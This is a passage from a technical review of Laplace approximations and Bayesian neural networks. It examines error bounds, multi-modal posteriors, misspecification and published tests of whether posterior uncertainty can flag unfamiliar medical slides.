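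Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights can stop this in a two-class problem. As δ grows, the standard deviation of the score s grows in proportion to δ, just as its mean m does. In the probit formula, m / √(1 + πs²/8), the growth cancels and the ratio approaches a constant. If μ is the centre of the Gaussian and v is its smallest variance in any direction, the mean is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ and the variance is at least v‖φ‖². The limiting confidence is therefore at most

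logistic(‖μ‖ / √(πv/8))

They prove a similar result for a Gaussian over all the layers.

The theorem holds without log-concavity because it doesn't require the Gaussian to resemble the posterior, or even to come from Bayes' rule. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the uncertainty is the right size. The limit on confidence depends heavily on v. With ‖μ‖ = 1, the limit is 0.83 when v = 1 but above 0.999999 when v = 0.01, which barely restricts confidence at all. More training data usually makes v smaller, which weakens the guarantee. A wider prior strengthens it but also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs.

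Both effects appeared in the experiments. In four two-class problems built from standard image sets, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images by 100. The ordinary networks' average confidence on these images was at least 98.8%, compared with between 51% and 68% for last-layer Laplace. But last-layer Laplace also lowered average confidence on ordinary handwritten digits, from 99.9% to 79.4%.

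The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, and experiments with more classes had mixed results. When the input was noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace had an average confidence of 17.4% on a 10-class CIFAR-10 network but 99.9% on a 10-class network for handwritten digits. A Kronecker-factored approximation over all the layers of the digits network had an average confidence of 55.6%. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data, but the last-layer result on digits is a clear exception.

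Even with two classes, the confidence need not approach one half far from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace this to the variance of the score, which grows only with the square of the distance from the data. They add a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions) that represents infinitely many extra ReLU features and has variance that grows with the cube of the distance. The score's standard deviation then grows faster than its mean, so the confidence approaches one half far from the data. The extension works on an already trained network and leaves its predictions near the data unaffected.

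Distance here means how large the input values are. An image multiplied by 100 or 2,000 is no longer a valid image. A slide from an unfamiliar hospital has pixel values in the same range as the training slides, so results about what happens as distance goes to infinity do not cover it.

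## Guarantees for several modes and for functions instead of weights

When a posterior has several peaks, an engineer can put a Gaussian on each one. This method now has an error bound, but the bound applies only if the engineer knows all the peaks. Other researchers have avoided this problem by proving results about the function the network computes, so that peaks whose weights compute the same function count as one.

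### One Gaussian per peak

Let θ₁, …, θ_K be the local minima of the negative log posterior L, and let H₁, …, H_K be the Hessians there. The multi-modal Laplace approximation is the mixture

q(θ) = Σ c_k N(θ_k, H_k⁻¹), with c_k proportional to exp(−L(θ_k)) / √(det H_k)

where the weights c_k add up to 1. Each one is proportional to the Laplace estimate of the integral Z around its own peak, so it depends on the peak's width as well as its height. Suppose a posterior over a single parameter has one peak with a curvature of 400, and another that is about seven times lower (a factor of e²) but has a curvature of only 4. The lower peak is ten times as wide and gets 58% of the probability. The ordinary Laplace approximation would sit on the higher peak and miss the majority.

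With many parameters, small errors in the curvature change c_k greatly. For a last layer with 5,130 weights, overestimating every curvature at one peak by 1% lowers that peak's share relative to the others by a factor of about 100 billion.

*Gaussian Approximations for Probability Measures on R^d* (2016) contains an early limit theorem for such mixtures. If only finitely many parameter values explain the data, the posterior approaches a Gaussian mixture. The prior does not affect the shape of each Gaussian, but it can affect how much of the probability each one holds. Egéa and colleagues give an example in which −1 and 1 fit the data equally well and the prior is a Gaussian centred on −1. In the limit, the peak at −1 holds 98% of the probability and the peak at 1 holds 2%. The prior's influence eventually fades as data accumulate if there is one best fit, but if there are several, the choice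 of weight decay can permanently affect how much a disagreement between them counts.

The main result of Egéa and colleagues is a bound for finite n. If the posterior's tails are no heavier than those of the fitted Gaussians, one version of it is

Hellinger distance ≤ 13 d^(3/2) M / (√n ρ³) + 2^(d/2 + 2) (K + 2) exp(−ρ² n^(1/3) / (8M^(2/3)))

As before, ρ² is the smallest curvature per example at any peak, and 6M bounds the third derivatives nearby. The first term shrinks as 1/√n. The second contains a factor that grows exponentially with d, but the exponential decay in n^(1/3) outweighs it once n is large compared with d³, so the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with d.

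The number of peaks, K, hardly matters. For example, a tanh network with one input, ten hidden units and one output has 31 weights and 3.7 billion equivalent copies of each peak. Even with K = 3.7 billion, the second term is less than a billionth when n = 10,000, M = 0.01 and ρ = 1, while the first term is 0.22.

### Checking the assumptions against a network

The theorem requires finitely many minima, a positive definite Hessian at each, neighbourhoods around them that don't overlap, and a density that falls off like a Gaussian everywhere else.

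Reordering and sign flips satisfy the first condition because they produce only finitely many copies, but rescaling produces a continuum. Laurent and colleagues write the posterior as an average over the finite set of reorderings, nested inside a continuous average over rescalings, and no finite set of Gaussians reproduces the continuous part exactly. Weight decay removes the freedom to rescale, but split ReLU units can still leave a curve of equally good weights, and therefore infinitely many minima whose Hessians are not positive definite.

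The neighbourhoods have a radius of at most 1/(Mn)^(1/3), or about 0.2 in the example, so the neighbourhoods of well-separated peaks don't overlap. But if a low-loss path connects two peaks, the density stays high along the path outside both neighbourhoods, which violates the tail condition.

A tanh network violates the useful form of the tail condition even without such paths. A tanh unit's output never exceeds 1, so increasing its incoming weights eventually stops changing the fit, and beyond that point only the prior makes the density fall. In the example, the total curvature at the peak is at least 10,000 in every direction, while a prior with α = 1 contributes a curvature of only 1 far from the peak. The full theorem allows heavier tails, but with a penalty that grows exponentially with d. Here the second term would rise from less than a billionth to more than 10⁶⁰. Egéa and colleagues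 acknowledge that Bayesian problems don't always meet their tail conditions. They also prove the 1/√n rate under a weaker condition, but without an explicit constant.

Their own network test used two tanh units, seven weights and eight peaks. As the measurement noise shrank, samples from the mixture became better substitutes for posterior samples, at about the rate the theory predicts. However, a network of this size has eight equivalent weight settings for each function, so the eight peaks are presumably copies of one another. Anyone who finds one can write down the other seven, and including them changes no prediction. The test therefore doesn't show how the method handles peaks that make different predictions, which are the ones that matter for a safety flag.

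### Finding the peaks

Egéa and colleagues assume that all the relevant peaks are known and leave the effect of missed ones to future work. If the missed peaks hold a share p of the posterior and the mixture puts almost no probability near them, the total variation distance between the two is at least about p. We can't work out p from the peaks already found, because their shares c_k add up to 1 however many peaks are missing.

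The usual way to look for peaks is to train again from a new random start. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, puts the chance that the next run finds a new peak at the share of runs so far whose peak was found only once. Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks. If no two of them reached the same peak, the estimate is 100%, and the runs give no sign that the search is close to finding every peak.

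For the theorem to cover a deployed network, someone would therefore have to prove that the peaks nobody has found hold little probability. The network would also have to use a smooth activation function and have no redundant units, and the theorem would need a tail condition that allows for units whose output levels off.

### Several trained networks

In practice, engineers use only a few peaks. A deep ensemble typically averages, with equal weight, the predictions of about five networks trained from different random starts. This amounts to a mixture of Gaussians with zero width, one at each network's trained weights. In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) gave the Gaussians width by fitting a last-layer Laplace approximation to each network, then averaged the resulting predictions.

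One peak gives the slide a tumour probability of 0.99 and the other gives 0.02. If three of five networks converge to the first peak and two to the second, their average prediction is 0.60 and the variance is 0.23, so a flag based on either would probably send the slide to a pathologist.

The width helps when the networks agree, because uncertainty about each network's last layer can still pull the averaged probability towards one half.

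Eschenhagen and colleagues weight the networks equally. They argue that networks that differ only in their random initialization should have about the same estimate of Z, and they found little variation in practice. Equal weights are a sensible convention, but the formula for c_k would give one network 22,000 times the weight of another if their estimates of log Z differed by 10.

The table lists the computing resources the methods use for a wide residual network on the CIFAR-10 test images. MultiSWAG, an earlier method, fits a Gaussian to snapshots of each network's weights and predicts by sampling weights from these Gaussians.

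| Method | Networks | Fitting after training | Prediction | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | None | 1.2 s | 11 MB |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | 43 s | 1.1 s | 12 MB |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | None | 3.8 s | 55 MB |
| Mixture of last-layer Laplace approximations | 5 | 156 s | 4.0 s | 58 MB |
| MultiSWAG | 5 | 6,718 s | 114 s | 2,200 MB |

Adding the Laplace approximations to an existing ensemble takes almost no extra computation. Training five networks instead of one adds more computation, which the table leaves out. Eschenhagen and colleagues also tried the method on a single network containing several independent subnetworks, and it remained competitive.

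One guarantee extends the earlier two-class result about inputs far from the training data to any number of classes. If each class's weight vector has length 1 and a smallest variance of 1, a 10-class network's confidence is at most 0.73 in the limit of infinite distance from the data. As in the two-class result, a small variance makes the bound nearly useless. For a mixture, the bound is the weighted average of its components' bounds, so adding networks does not by itself lower it. The proof assumes a ReLU network without bias terms and uses the probit formula in place of the exact average.

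Neither method has a coverage guarantee, meaning a proof that its uncertainty ranges contain the truth at a stated rate. If the five networks were independent draws from the exact posterior and all agreed about a slide, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 45% of the posterior disagrees with them. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 agreeing networks. Even these numbers are optimistic, because real training runs are not draws from the posterior, and training may rarely reach a peak that holds half the probability.

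Total variation distance is also uninformative here, because a deep ensemble puts all its probability on a few points, and the posterior gives each of those points probability zero. The distance is therefore exactly 1, however many networks the ensemble has. It is also 1 for the last-layer mixture, which fixes all the earlier weights. A useful guarantee for an ensemble would have to be about predictions. For example, it could give the probability that at least one member represents any function that holds a certain share of the posterior.

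### Posteriors as mixtures of log-concave densities

Another approach represents the posterior exactly, as a mixture of infinitely many log-concave densities, so it doesn't require finding every peak. For example, suppose the posterior over a single weight w has two equal Gaussian peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a variance of 0.6. The density dips between them, and the curvature of its negative logarithm falls to −1.11 at w = 0.

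Let ξ be w plus random noise with a variance of 0.9. Knowing ξ adds a curvature of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, everywhere. This cancels the dip, so the distribution of w given ξ is log-concave. The distribution of ξ is the original posterior blurred by the noise. Its two peaks each have a variance of 1.5 and merge into a single log-concave peak. A computer can therefore draw ξ first and then w given ξ, both from log-concave densities, for which there are sampling methods with proven running times.

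The trick fails for well-separated peaks. If each peak has a variance of 0.01, the curvature between them falls to −9,900. The noise variance can then be at most about 0.0001, which is far too small to merge the peaks.

McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors*, applied this to networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, adding one neuron at a time. With a Gaussian prior, their proof requires the prior to be narrow. Later that year, McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, treated all the neurons together. They fixed the output weights and used a uniform prior over incoming weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 for each neuron. The main condition is

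Kd ≥ C(βN)²

where K is now the number of neurons, d the number of inputs to each, N the number of examples and β the strength with which each example counts. In ordinary regression, β is one over the noise variance.

With targets and outputs between −1 and 1 and a gently curved activation, C is about 480. For 50,000 examples and β = 1, the network would need more than a trillion weights. With 11 million weights, βN can be at most about 150, so the 50,000 examples together count as at most about 150 ordinary ones. A second condition then limits the network to seven neurons, each with about 1.6 million inputs. McDonald and Barron suggest reaching that many inputs by repeating each one many times. This doesn't change the set of possible functions, but it is equivalent to a prior more tightly concentrated around zero.

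The theorem therefore applies where the data have little influence, and McDonald and Barron write that they could not combine fast sampling with control of the prediction error. They conjecture that Kd > CβN is enough, which would be far easier to satisfy. To cover a deployed classifier, the theorem would also have to be extended to many layers, trainable output weights and a classification loss. Even then, it would justify sampling from the posterior, so the engineer would no longer need the Laplace approximation.

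### Quantities computed from the network

The posterior of a quantity computed from the weights can be nearly Gaussian even when the posterior of the weights is not. In the earlier example, f(x) = w₁w₂x, the posterior of the weights is concentrated along curves on which the slope w₁w₂ is constant, so the posterior of the slope is a single narrow peak.

A functional is a number computed from a function. A Bernstein–von Mises theorem for a functional shows that its posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, and that its 95% posterior intervals contain the true value for about 95% of data sets.

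*Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (Liu, 2019) proves such a theorem for the importance of an input variable, defined as the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to that variable. The result holds even though many weight settings give the same function. Noise makes this average positive even for an irrelevant variable, so Liu first subtracts a correction.

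The theorem assumes regression with a known noise level, a sparse ReLU network (one with most of its weights at zero), weights no larger than 1, and a posterior that already concentrates on the right function. The width must also grow more slowly than √n, where n is the number of training examples. Liu argues that popular architectures satisfy this because they have about 1,000 output units, while ImageNet has 14 million images and √14,000,000 is about 3,700. By the same informal test, a ResNet-18 with 512 features and 50,000 training images fails, because 512 is more than √50,000, which is about 224.

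*Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (Wang and Ročková, 2020) covers two other functionals, the average output over the training inputs and the average squared output. The true function must have a suitable degree of smoothness but doesn't have to be a network. The paper uses a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each weight below the last layer some probability of being exactly zero, and a network whose depth grows with log n.

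Wang and Ročková's proof for the average shows why a single prediction is harder. The proof compares the posterior density of a function with that of a slightly shifted copy. To shift the average, they only have to change the bias of the last layer, which moves every output by the same amount without changing the hidden layers. An average that weights some inputs more than others requires an uneven shift, which the last layer has to produce from its existing features. They could not show that the features are always rich enough for this, and left such averages open.

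A flag concerns one slide, so it requires the most uneven weighting, with all the weight on that slide. With 10,000 training slides and a noise variance of 1, the theorem for the average gives a standard deviation of about 0.01, but two networks can have the same average over those slides and still disagree completely about a new one.

### Coverage for the whole function

Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, give a guarantee for the whole function, which is closer to what a flag needs. They split the data in two, train a network on the first half, freeze everything below the last layer, and compute the last layer's posterior from the second half. Ordinary last-layer methods use the same labels for both steps, which the split avoids. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that reusing the labels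 also means the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't cover a Bayesian output layer, because the theorem assumes a model specified in advance.

Splitting the data is not enough. Franssen and Szabó take a network whose output is never negative and add a layer with a single ReLU unit just before the output. The function is unchanged, but the last layer now has only one feature, so its posterior can do little more than scale the whole function up or down, and it greatly understates the uncertainty. To exclude such cases, they assume that the features are nearly orthogonal, meaning roughly that none duplicates the others. They also assume a sparse network, known smoothness and noise, and training that gets close to the best possible fit.

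Their guarantee concerns a ball of functions around the posterior mean that holds, say, 95% of the posterior. The ball contains the true function with high probability if its radius is multiplied by a constant times log³ n, which is about 1,270 for n = 50,000 examples. The typical error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β + d)), where β now measures smoothness and d is the number of inputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs, so with β = 1 and 50,000 examples this factor is 0.996, hardly better than with no data. Real images have structure that may make the problem easier, but the theorem doesn't use it.

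In simulations with one input, Franssen and Szabó trained ordinary dense networks on 1,000 to 50,000 examples and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the ball contained the true function.

| Radius multiplied by | First test function | Second test function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| √(log n) | 85–93% | 0.3–83% |
| log n | 95–100% | 93–100% |

The balls in the first row were too small because the posterior left out the error in the frozen features. The Laplace approximation could not have caused these failures, because it is exact for a last layer with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

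Even the inflated balls limit only the average error over inputs, so the error on one slide could be much larger. Franssen and Szabó also simulated bands that must contain the true function at every input. When widened by a factor of log n, the bands did so in about 95% of runs or more, but there is no matching theorem. In both the theorem and the simulations, new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so neither covers slides from an unfamiliar hospital.

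## Why an accurate posterior need not give a correct flag

Relying on a Laplace-based flag means assuming that the Gaussian is close to the posterior and that the posterior is uncertain where the network is wrong. The error bounds cover only the first assumption. If the exact posterior gives a wrong diagnosis a confidence of 0.99, an excellent approximation also gives it about 0.99, and the flag misses the slide.

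### From posterior error to flag error

If the total variation distance between the Gaussian and the posterior is proven to be at most 0.05, every class probability differs by at most 0.05 between the two, and so does the confidence. The table shows how this affects a flag that sends a slide to a pathologist when the confidence is below 0.90.

| Confidence under the Gaussian | Possible confidence under the exact posterior | Decision of an exact flag |
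|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.92 to 1.00 | Certainly no flag |
| 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.97 | Undecided |
| 0.84 | 0.79 to 0.89 | Certainly a flag |

An engineer can remove the undecided cases on the dangerous side by raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. Every slide with an exact confidence below 0.90 has an approximate confidence below 0.95, so it is flagged. The higher threshold also gives the pathologist more work. If 300 of 10,000 slides have an approximate confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the pathologist receives 300 more.

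A higher threshold also requires a smaller bound. With a threshold of 0.90 and a bound above 0.10, no slide can count as safely unflagged, because its approximate confidence would have to exceed 1. With a threshold of 0.99, the bound must be below 0.01. The leading terms of the bounds shrink as 1/√n, so reducing the bound from 0.10 to 0.01 takes about 100 times as much data.

The bound is less useful for other scores. A total variation distance of 0.05 also limits the error in the variance of a class probability to 0.05, but that is a large error for a quantity that can't exceed 0.25. If the flag's threshold is a variance of 0.04, the bound can't show that any slide falls below it, even one on which every network sampled from the Gaussian agrees. The 5% of the posterior that the Gaussian misses could hold networks that give the opposite answer.

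Even if a bound keeps the errors in the weights' mean and covariance small, the errors in the outputs can be large. In a linearised network, the variance of a score is J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, where J(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights and Σ is the covariance of the weights. An error in Σ can therefore be multiplied by up to the squared length of J(x). If that length is 30, an error of 0.001 in the weights' variance can become an error of 0.9 in the score's variance.

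An approximation can match a score's mean and variance exactly and still give the wrong confidence. Take a two-class score with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. If its distribution is Gaussian, the averaged probability is about 0.87. Suppose instead that the score is 3.41 with posterior probability 96% and −6.80 with probability 4%. The mean and standard deviation are the same, but the averaged probability is 0.93, so a flag with a threshold of 0.90 treats the two cases differently.

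### When the model does not contain the truth

Suppose the Laplace approximation has no error. The model is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, with a noise variance of 1 and a prior with α = 1. It is trained on 10,000 inputs, half at x = −1, where y averages −1, and half at x = 1, where y averages 1. The posterior for w is exactly Gaussian, with a mean very close to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

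The true curve could bulge upwards between those points and reach 3 at x = 0.5, but the model would still predict 0.5 there, with a standard deviation of 0.005. This is half the standard deviation at the training inputs, so any threshold that flags the new input also flags all the training inputs. More data at −1 and 1 would make the model even more certain.

This is misspecification, meaning that the true relationship is not among the functions the model can represent. The posterior measures uncertainty about which of the model's functions is best and does not account for the possibility that all of them are wrong. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, make the same point in passing, then assume a correct model to see whether that removes the problem.

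A neural network is far more flexible than a straight line, so it is less likely to fail in this way. But every classifier with a fixed list of classes is misspecified for inputs that belong to none of them. For example, a classifier that labels slides "tumour" or "healthy" must give those two classes probabilities that add up to 1, even for a slide that shows only a smear of ink.

### What the prior decides

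In D'Angelo and Henning's simplest example, the model is correct and has only two candidate functions, g and h, which disagree at every input. The data come from g. Once the training data rule out h, the posterior puts all its probability on g, and the uncertainty disappears everywhere, including on inputs unlike any in the training set.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs the opposite case, in which a flag based on the exact posterior works perfectly. All the training inputs are at x = 0, where the labels are coin flips. The label at x = 1 equals a hidden bit that has no effect at x = 0. The posterior gives each possible label at x = 1 a probability of one half however large the training set grows, but a single labelled example at x = 1 would reveal the bit.

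Almost as much of the uncertainty remains when the training set may contain an occasional relevant example. Suppose one input in 100,000 is at x = 1, and its label matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. By Young's bound, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains on average after 50,000 examples.

The two examples differ in how tightly the prior ties the label of an unfamiliar input to the labels in the training set. In a neural network, the architecture and the prior over weights jointly determine how tight this tie is, and engineers usually choose both for other reasons. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) note in *FSP-Laplace* that the standard prior, an independent Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, is popular because it makes the computation tractable. It encodes assumptions that are probably false, such as the independence of the weights, though people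 often regard it as uninformative. Cinquin and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to write down a good prior over weights, because nobody knows what an individual weight means.

The choice of prior precision α affects a linearised Laplace flag because directions in weight space that leave the training outputs unchanged keep their prior variance of 1/α. Changing α from 25 to 1 therefore multiplies their contribution to the score variance on an unfamiliar slide by 25, and the training data contain no information about which value is right for those directions.

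Deep ensembles have a similar problem. Young analysed a case in which each network fits the training data exactly, and found that the ensemble's variance on a new input is initialisation noise whose size depends on a training setting. In another case, training brings every network to the same predictor, so their disagreement falls to zero even though the true uncertainty does not.

### Exact inference in very wide networks

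Researchers often blame a poor flag on a poor approximation. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, removed the approximation to see what was left. With a suitable prior, a network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide, and for regression the exact posterior then has a formula. The variance of the output at a new input x is

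k(x, x) − Σ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the training inputs, the βᵢ depend on x and the data, and the kernel k is the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs.

The widely used radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between its inputs and falls quickly as they move apart. The first term is then constant, and the sum resembles an estimate of how densely the training data surround x. The uncertainty is low near the data and high elsewhere, as required for flagging unfamiliar inputs.

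An infinitely wide ReLU network has a different kernel, which does not behave like a measure of distance, and the first term of its posterior variance changes with x. Henning and colleagues computed the exact uncertainty with this kernel for training data in two clusters, and found that it followed the clusters much less closely than under the RBF kernel. They found a similar pattern when they sampled networks of ordinary width with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC. They concluded that Bayesian inference is "not intrinsically linked" to detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

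These experiments used low-dimensional problems. D'Angelo and Henning later applied the exact method to pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. The highest uncertainty for a digit was well above the lowest for a clothing image. This shows only that the two groups overlap, so it is weak evidence about how often a flag would fail. The kernel analysis is stronger because it shows that there is no general reason to expect uncertainty to rise away from the data.

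### Uncertainty about the label

A classifier's uncertainty concerns which of its labels is right, while a novelty flag has to detect whether the input came from a different source than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that refining the uncertainty estimate cannot turn it into a measure of novelty. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. Its confidence that the dogs were trucks had almost the same distribution as its confidence on real trucks, because the features that separate trucks from cars also put dogs on the truck side.

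Ambiguous but familiar inputs cause the opposite error. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of classes outside the training set with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

They also measured misses across 14 image classifiers and three sets of out-of-distribution images. A confidence threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images missed 66.5% of the out-of-distribution images on average. For the largest model, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, it missed 45% to 56%. A language model that judged the relationship between two sentences with 96% accuracy missed 96% of the examples from a similar data set built from image captions. This last result may be less alarming than it looks, because the tasks are similar and the model could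 well be right about the caption examples.

All these networks used a single setting of the weights, and a posterior might supply the disagreement they lack. Researchers often measure that disagreement with mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Like the variance across sampled networks, it is zero when the networks all give the same uncertain prediction for an ambiguous slide. This removes the confusion with ambiguous inputs, but it can't help with the dogs if all the networks in the posterior classify them as trucks.

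Li and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace by fitting a three-class last layer to features from a ResNet-18. As they increased the amount of training data, the posterior contracted and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until it was close to that of the MAP estimate alone. They argue more generally that with unlimited data the posterior collapses to a point, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

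Young's hidden bit is an exception to this argument, because a posterior does not contract in directions that the training data never constrain. Contraction matters most for last-layer Laplace when the features that respond to unfamiliar inputs also respond to familiar ones. The training data then constrain all the relevant weights, so networks sampled from the posterior make nearly the same predictions on the unfamiliar inputs.

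The network's features limit any last-layer method. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using examples of both. Even with that unrealistic advantage and the largest model, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on the harder images. Last-layer Laplace uses only the same features and sees no unfamiliar examples, so it is unlikely to do better.

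### Near-exact posteriors on shifted data

The most direct test is to compute a realistic network's posterior as accurately as possible and see how it behaves when the data change. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using HMC on 512 specialised processors for a 20-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier. They ran three independent chains and kept 240 weight settings from each. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

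The HMC result is a reference that only approximates the exact posterior. The chains agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for test images, according to a standard diagnostic, but differed widely on some of the weights. All of the chains may also have missed some regions of the posterior.

The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation, on ordinary test images and on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects. The last column is the average total variation distance between each method's class probabilities and HMC's on the corrupted images. SGLD samples using small batches of data, and the cyclical version adds momentum and a varying step size.

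| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.13 (one chain against the other two) |
| Cyclical SGLD | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.19 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.21 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.25 |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.33 |

HMC had the joint highest accuracy on ordinary images and the lowest on corrupted ones. Plain SGLD was farther from the reference than the cyclical version, yet more accurate on corrupted images. A closer match to the posterior therefore did not guarantee higher accuracy on shifted data. The distance between HMC chains, 0.13, is also larger than the 0.05 in the threshold example, so even HMC is not precise enough to determine whether borderline inputs should be flagged.

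*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the loss in accuracy to the prior. The corner pixels of the standard handwritten digits are always black, so the training data don't constrain the weights attached to them, and the exact posterior for those weights is the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights to zero, while each network drawn from the posterior has random values for them.

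This does no harm unless a corrupted image has bright corners. With a prior variance of 0.2 and 100 corner pixels at an intensity of 0.5, the random weights add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 to the input of every hidden unit. The same happens with any linear pattern that all the training inputs share. The HMC average classified 44% of heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for a single trained network.

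Low accuracy need not mean a high miss rate, because the random weights also make the sampled networks disagree, and that disagreement could trigger the flag. An engineer can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the trained network's own predictions and using the posterior only for the score, but the flag may then raise false alarms on images the network classifies correctly.

The 2021 HMC study measured detection using confidence as the score. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.88 for HMC and 0.85 for the ensemble. For CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the training data more, it was 0.857 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble. The better posterior helped only a little. A specialised detector based on distances between features reached 0.99 for house numbers and 0.88 for CIFAR-100.

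### Better priors and better targets

To address this problem, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior that gives a small variance to first-layer weights in directions along which the training inputs hardly vary. The weights attached to black corners then stay near zero, and accuracy on corrupted images improves. A later paper, *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022), reports considerably larger gains from the ShiftMatch method. ShiftMatch also helped ordinary networks and ensembles, so part of the problem was not specific to Bayesian averaging.

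However, a prior that keeps the network's predictions steady when the corners light up also suppresses the disagreement that would have revealed those inputs as unusual. D'Angelo and Henning describe this as a general conflict. They fitted noisy data from a periodic function with two priors, an RBF prior and one that favoured periodic functions. The periodic prior halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty did not rise away from the data. The RBF prior's uncertainty was a much better warning there. Both priors were reasonable, and the choice depends on whether the user wants the model to extrapolate beyond the data or abstain.

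Another reply is to state the prior in terms of functions. Cinquin and colleagues let the user choose a Gaussian process prior, for example one with an RBF kernel, and during training they penalise the network for representing functions that are unlikely under it. They then linearise the trained network and fit a Laplace approximation that includes the same penalty. They report better results where users have real prior knowledge, as in many scientific problems, and competitive results on standard tasks, including out-of-distribution detection.

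This makes the prior easier to interpret but doesn't guarantee the right behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The software can evaluate the penalty only at a finite set of user-supplied context points. D'Angelo and Henning criticised earlier methods of this kind because the user enforces the desired property only at chosen points, and choosing points that cover the unknown inputs is close to training on out-of-distribution examples. The linearised step also keeps only the part of the prior that the network's learned features can express. If the network gives a dog and a truck the same features, an RBF kernel on the original images can't separate them in this step.

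The best empirical evidence for Bayesian flags may come from small data sets, where the posterior has not yet contracted. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained ordinary and Bayesian networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of clothing, using entropy as the score for both.

| Training images | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, Bayesian network |
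|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

These gains are large, but the Bayesian network was also the better classifier, with 92.6% accuracy against 84.2% at 500 images, which may account for some of the difference. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images and pre-trained weights, its advantage when scored by entropy was only about one point or less on each of four tests. Mutual information, the recommended score for novelty in theory, did much worse there, with an AUROC of only 0.56 on images of textures, compared with 0.97 for entropy.

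The most persuasive reply is that the flag should find likely mistakes rather than novel inputs. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 slides from a new hospital correctly. A perfect novelty flag would send all 1,000 to the pathologist, while a perfect error flag would send only the 50 misclassified ones. Li and colleagues themselves argue that many users would prefer a model that works on images from a different hospital to one that only reports that the images are different. For finding likely mistakes, uncertainty about the label is the right quantity, and ambiguous slides should be flagged even if they are familiar.

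Using the flag to detect errors instead of novel inputs doesn't solve the problem of confident mistakes, since a dog that the network confidently classifies as a truck is both. An error flag also needs its probabilities to be accurate after the data change, and training only optimizes them for the training distribution.

Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, concludes that people should judge an approximate posterior by the quality of the decisions it leads to on held-out data, rather than by its closeness to an ideal. For example, if a missed tumour carries a loss of 100 and a review a loss of 5, skipping the review makes sense only when the chance of a miss is below 5%. A total variation bound of 0.05 allows the estimated loss from skipping to be off by 5, as much as the loss from the review itself. Counting missed tumours and reviews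 on labelled slides measures the loss directly, though Farquhar warns that performance can change even in settings that appear very similar.

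## How Laplace-based flags perform in tests

In published tests, the Laplace approximation usually makes a network less confident about unfamiliar inputs, but it does much less to separate them from familiar ones, which is what a flag depends on. If confidence falls on every input, an engineer has to lower the flag's threshold to keep the number of false alarms the same, and most of the benefit disappears.

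### Lower confidence, almost the same ranking

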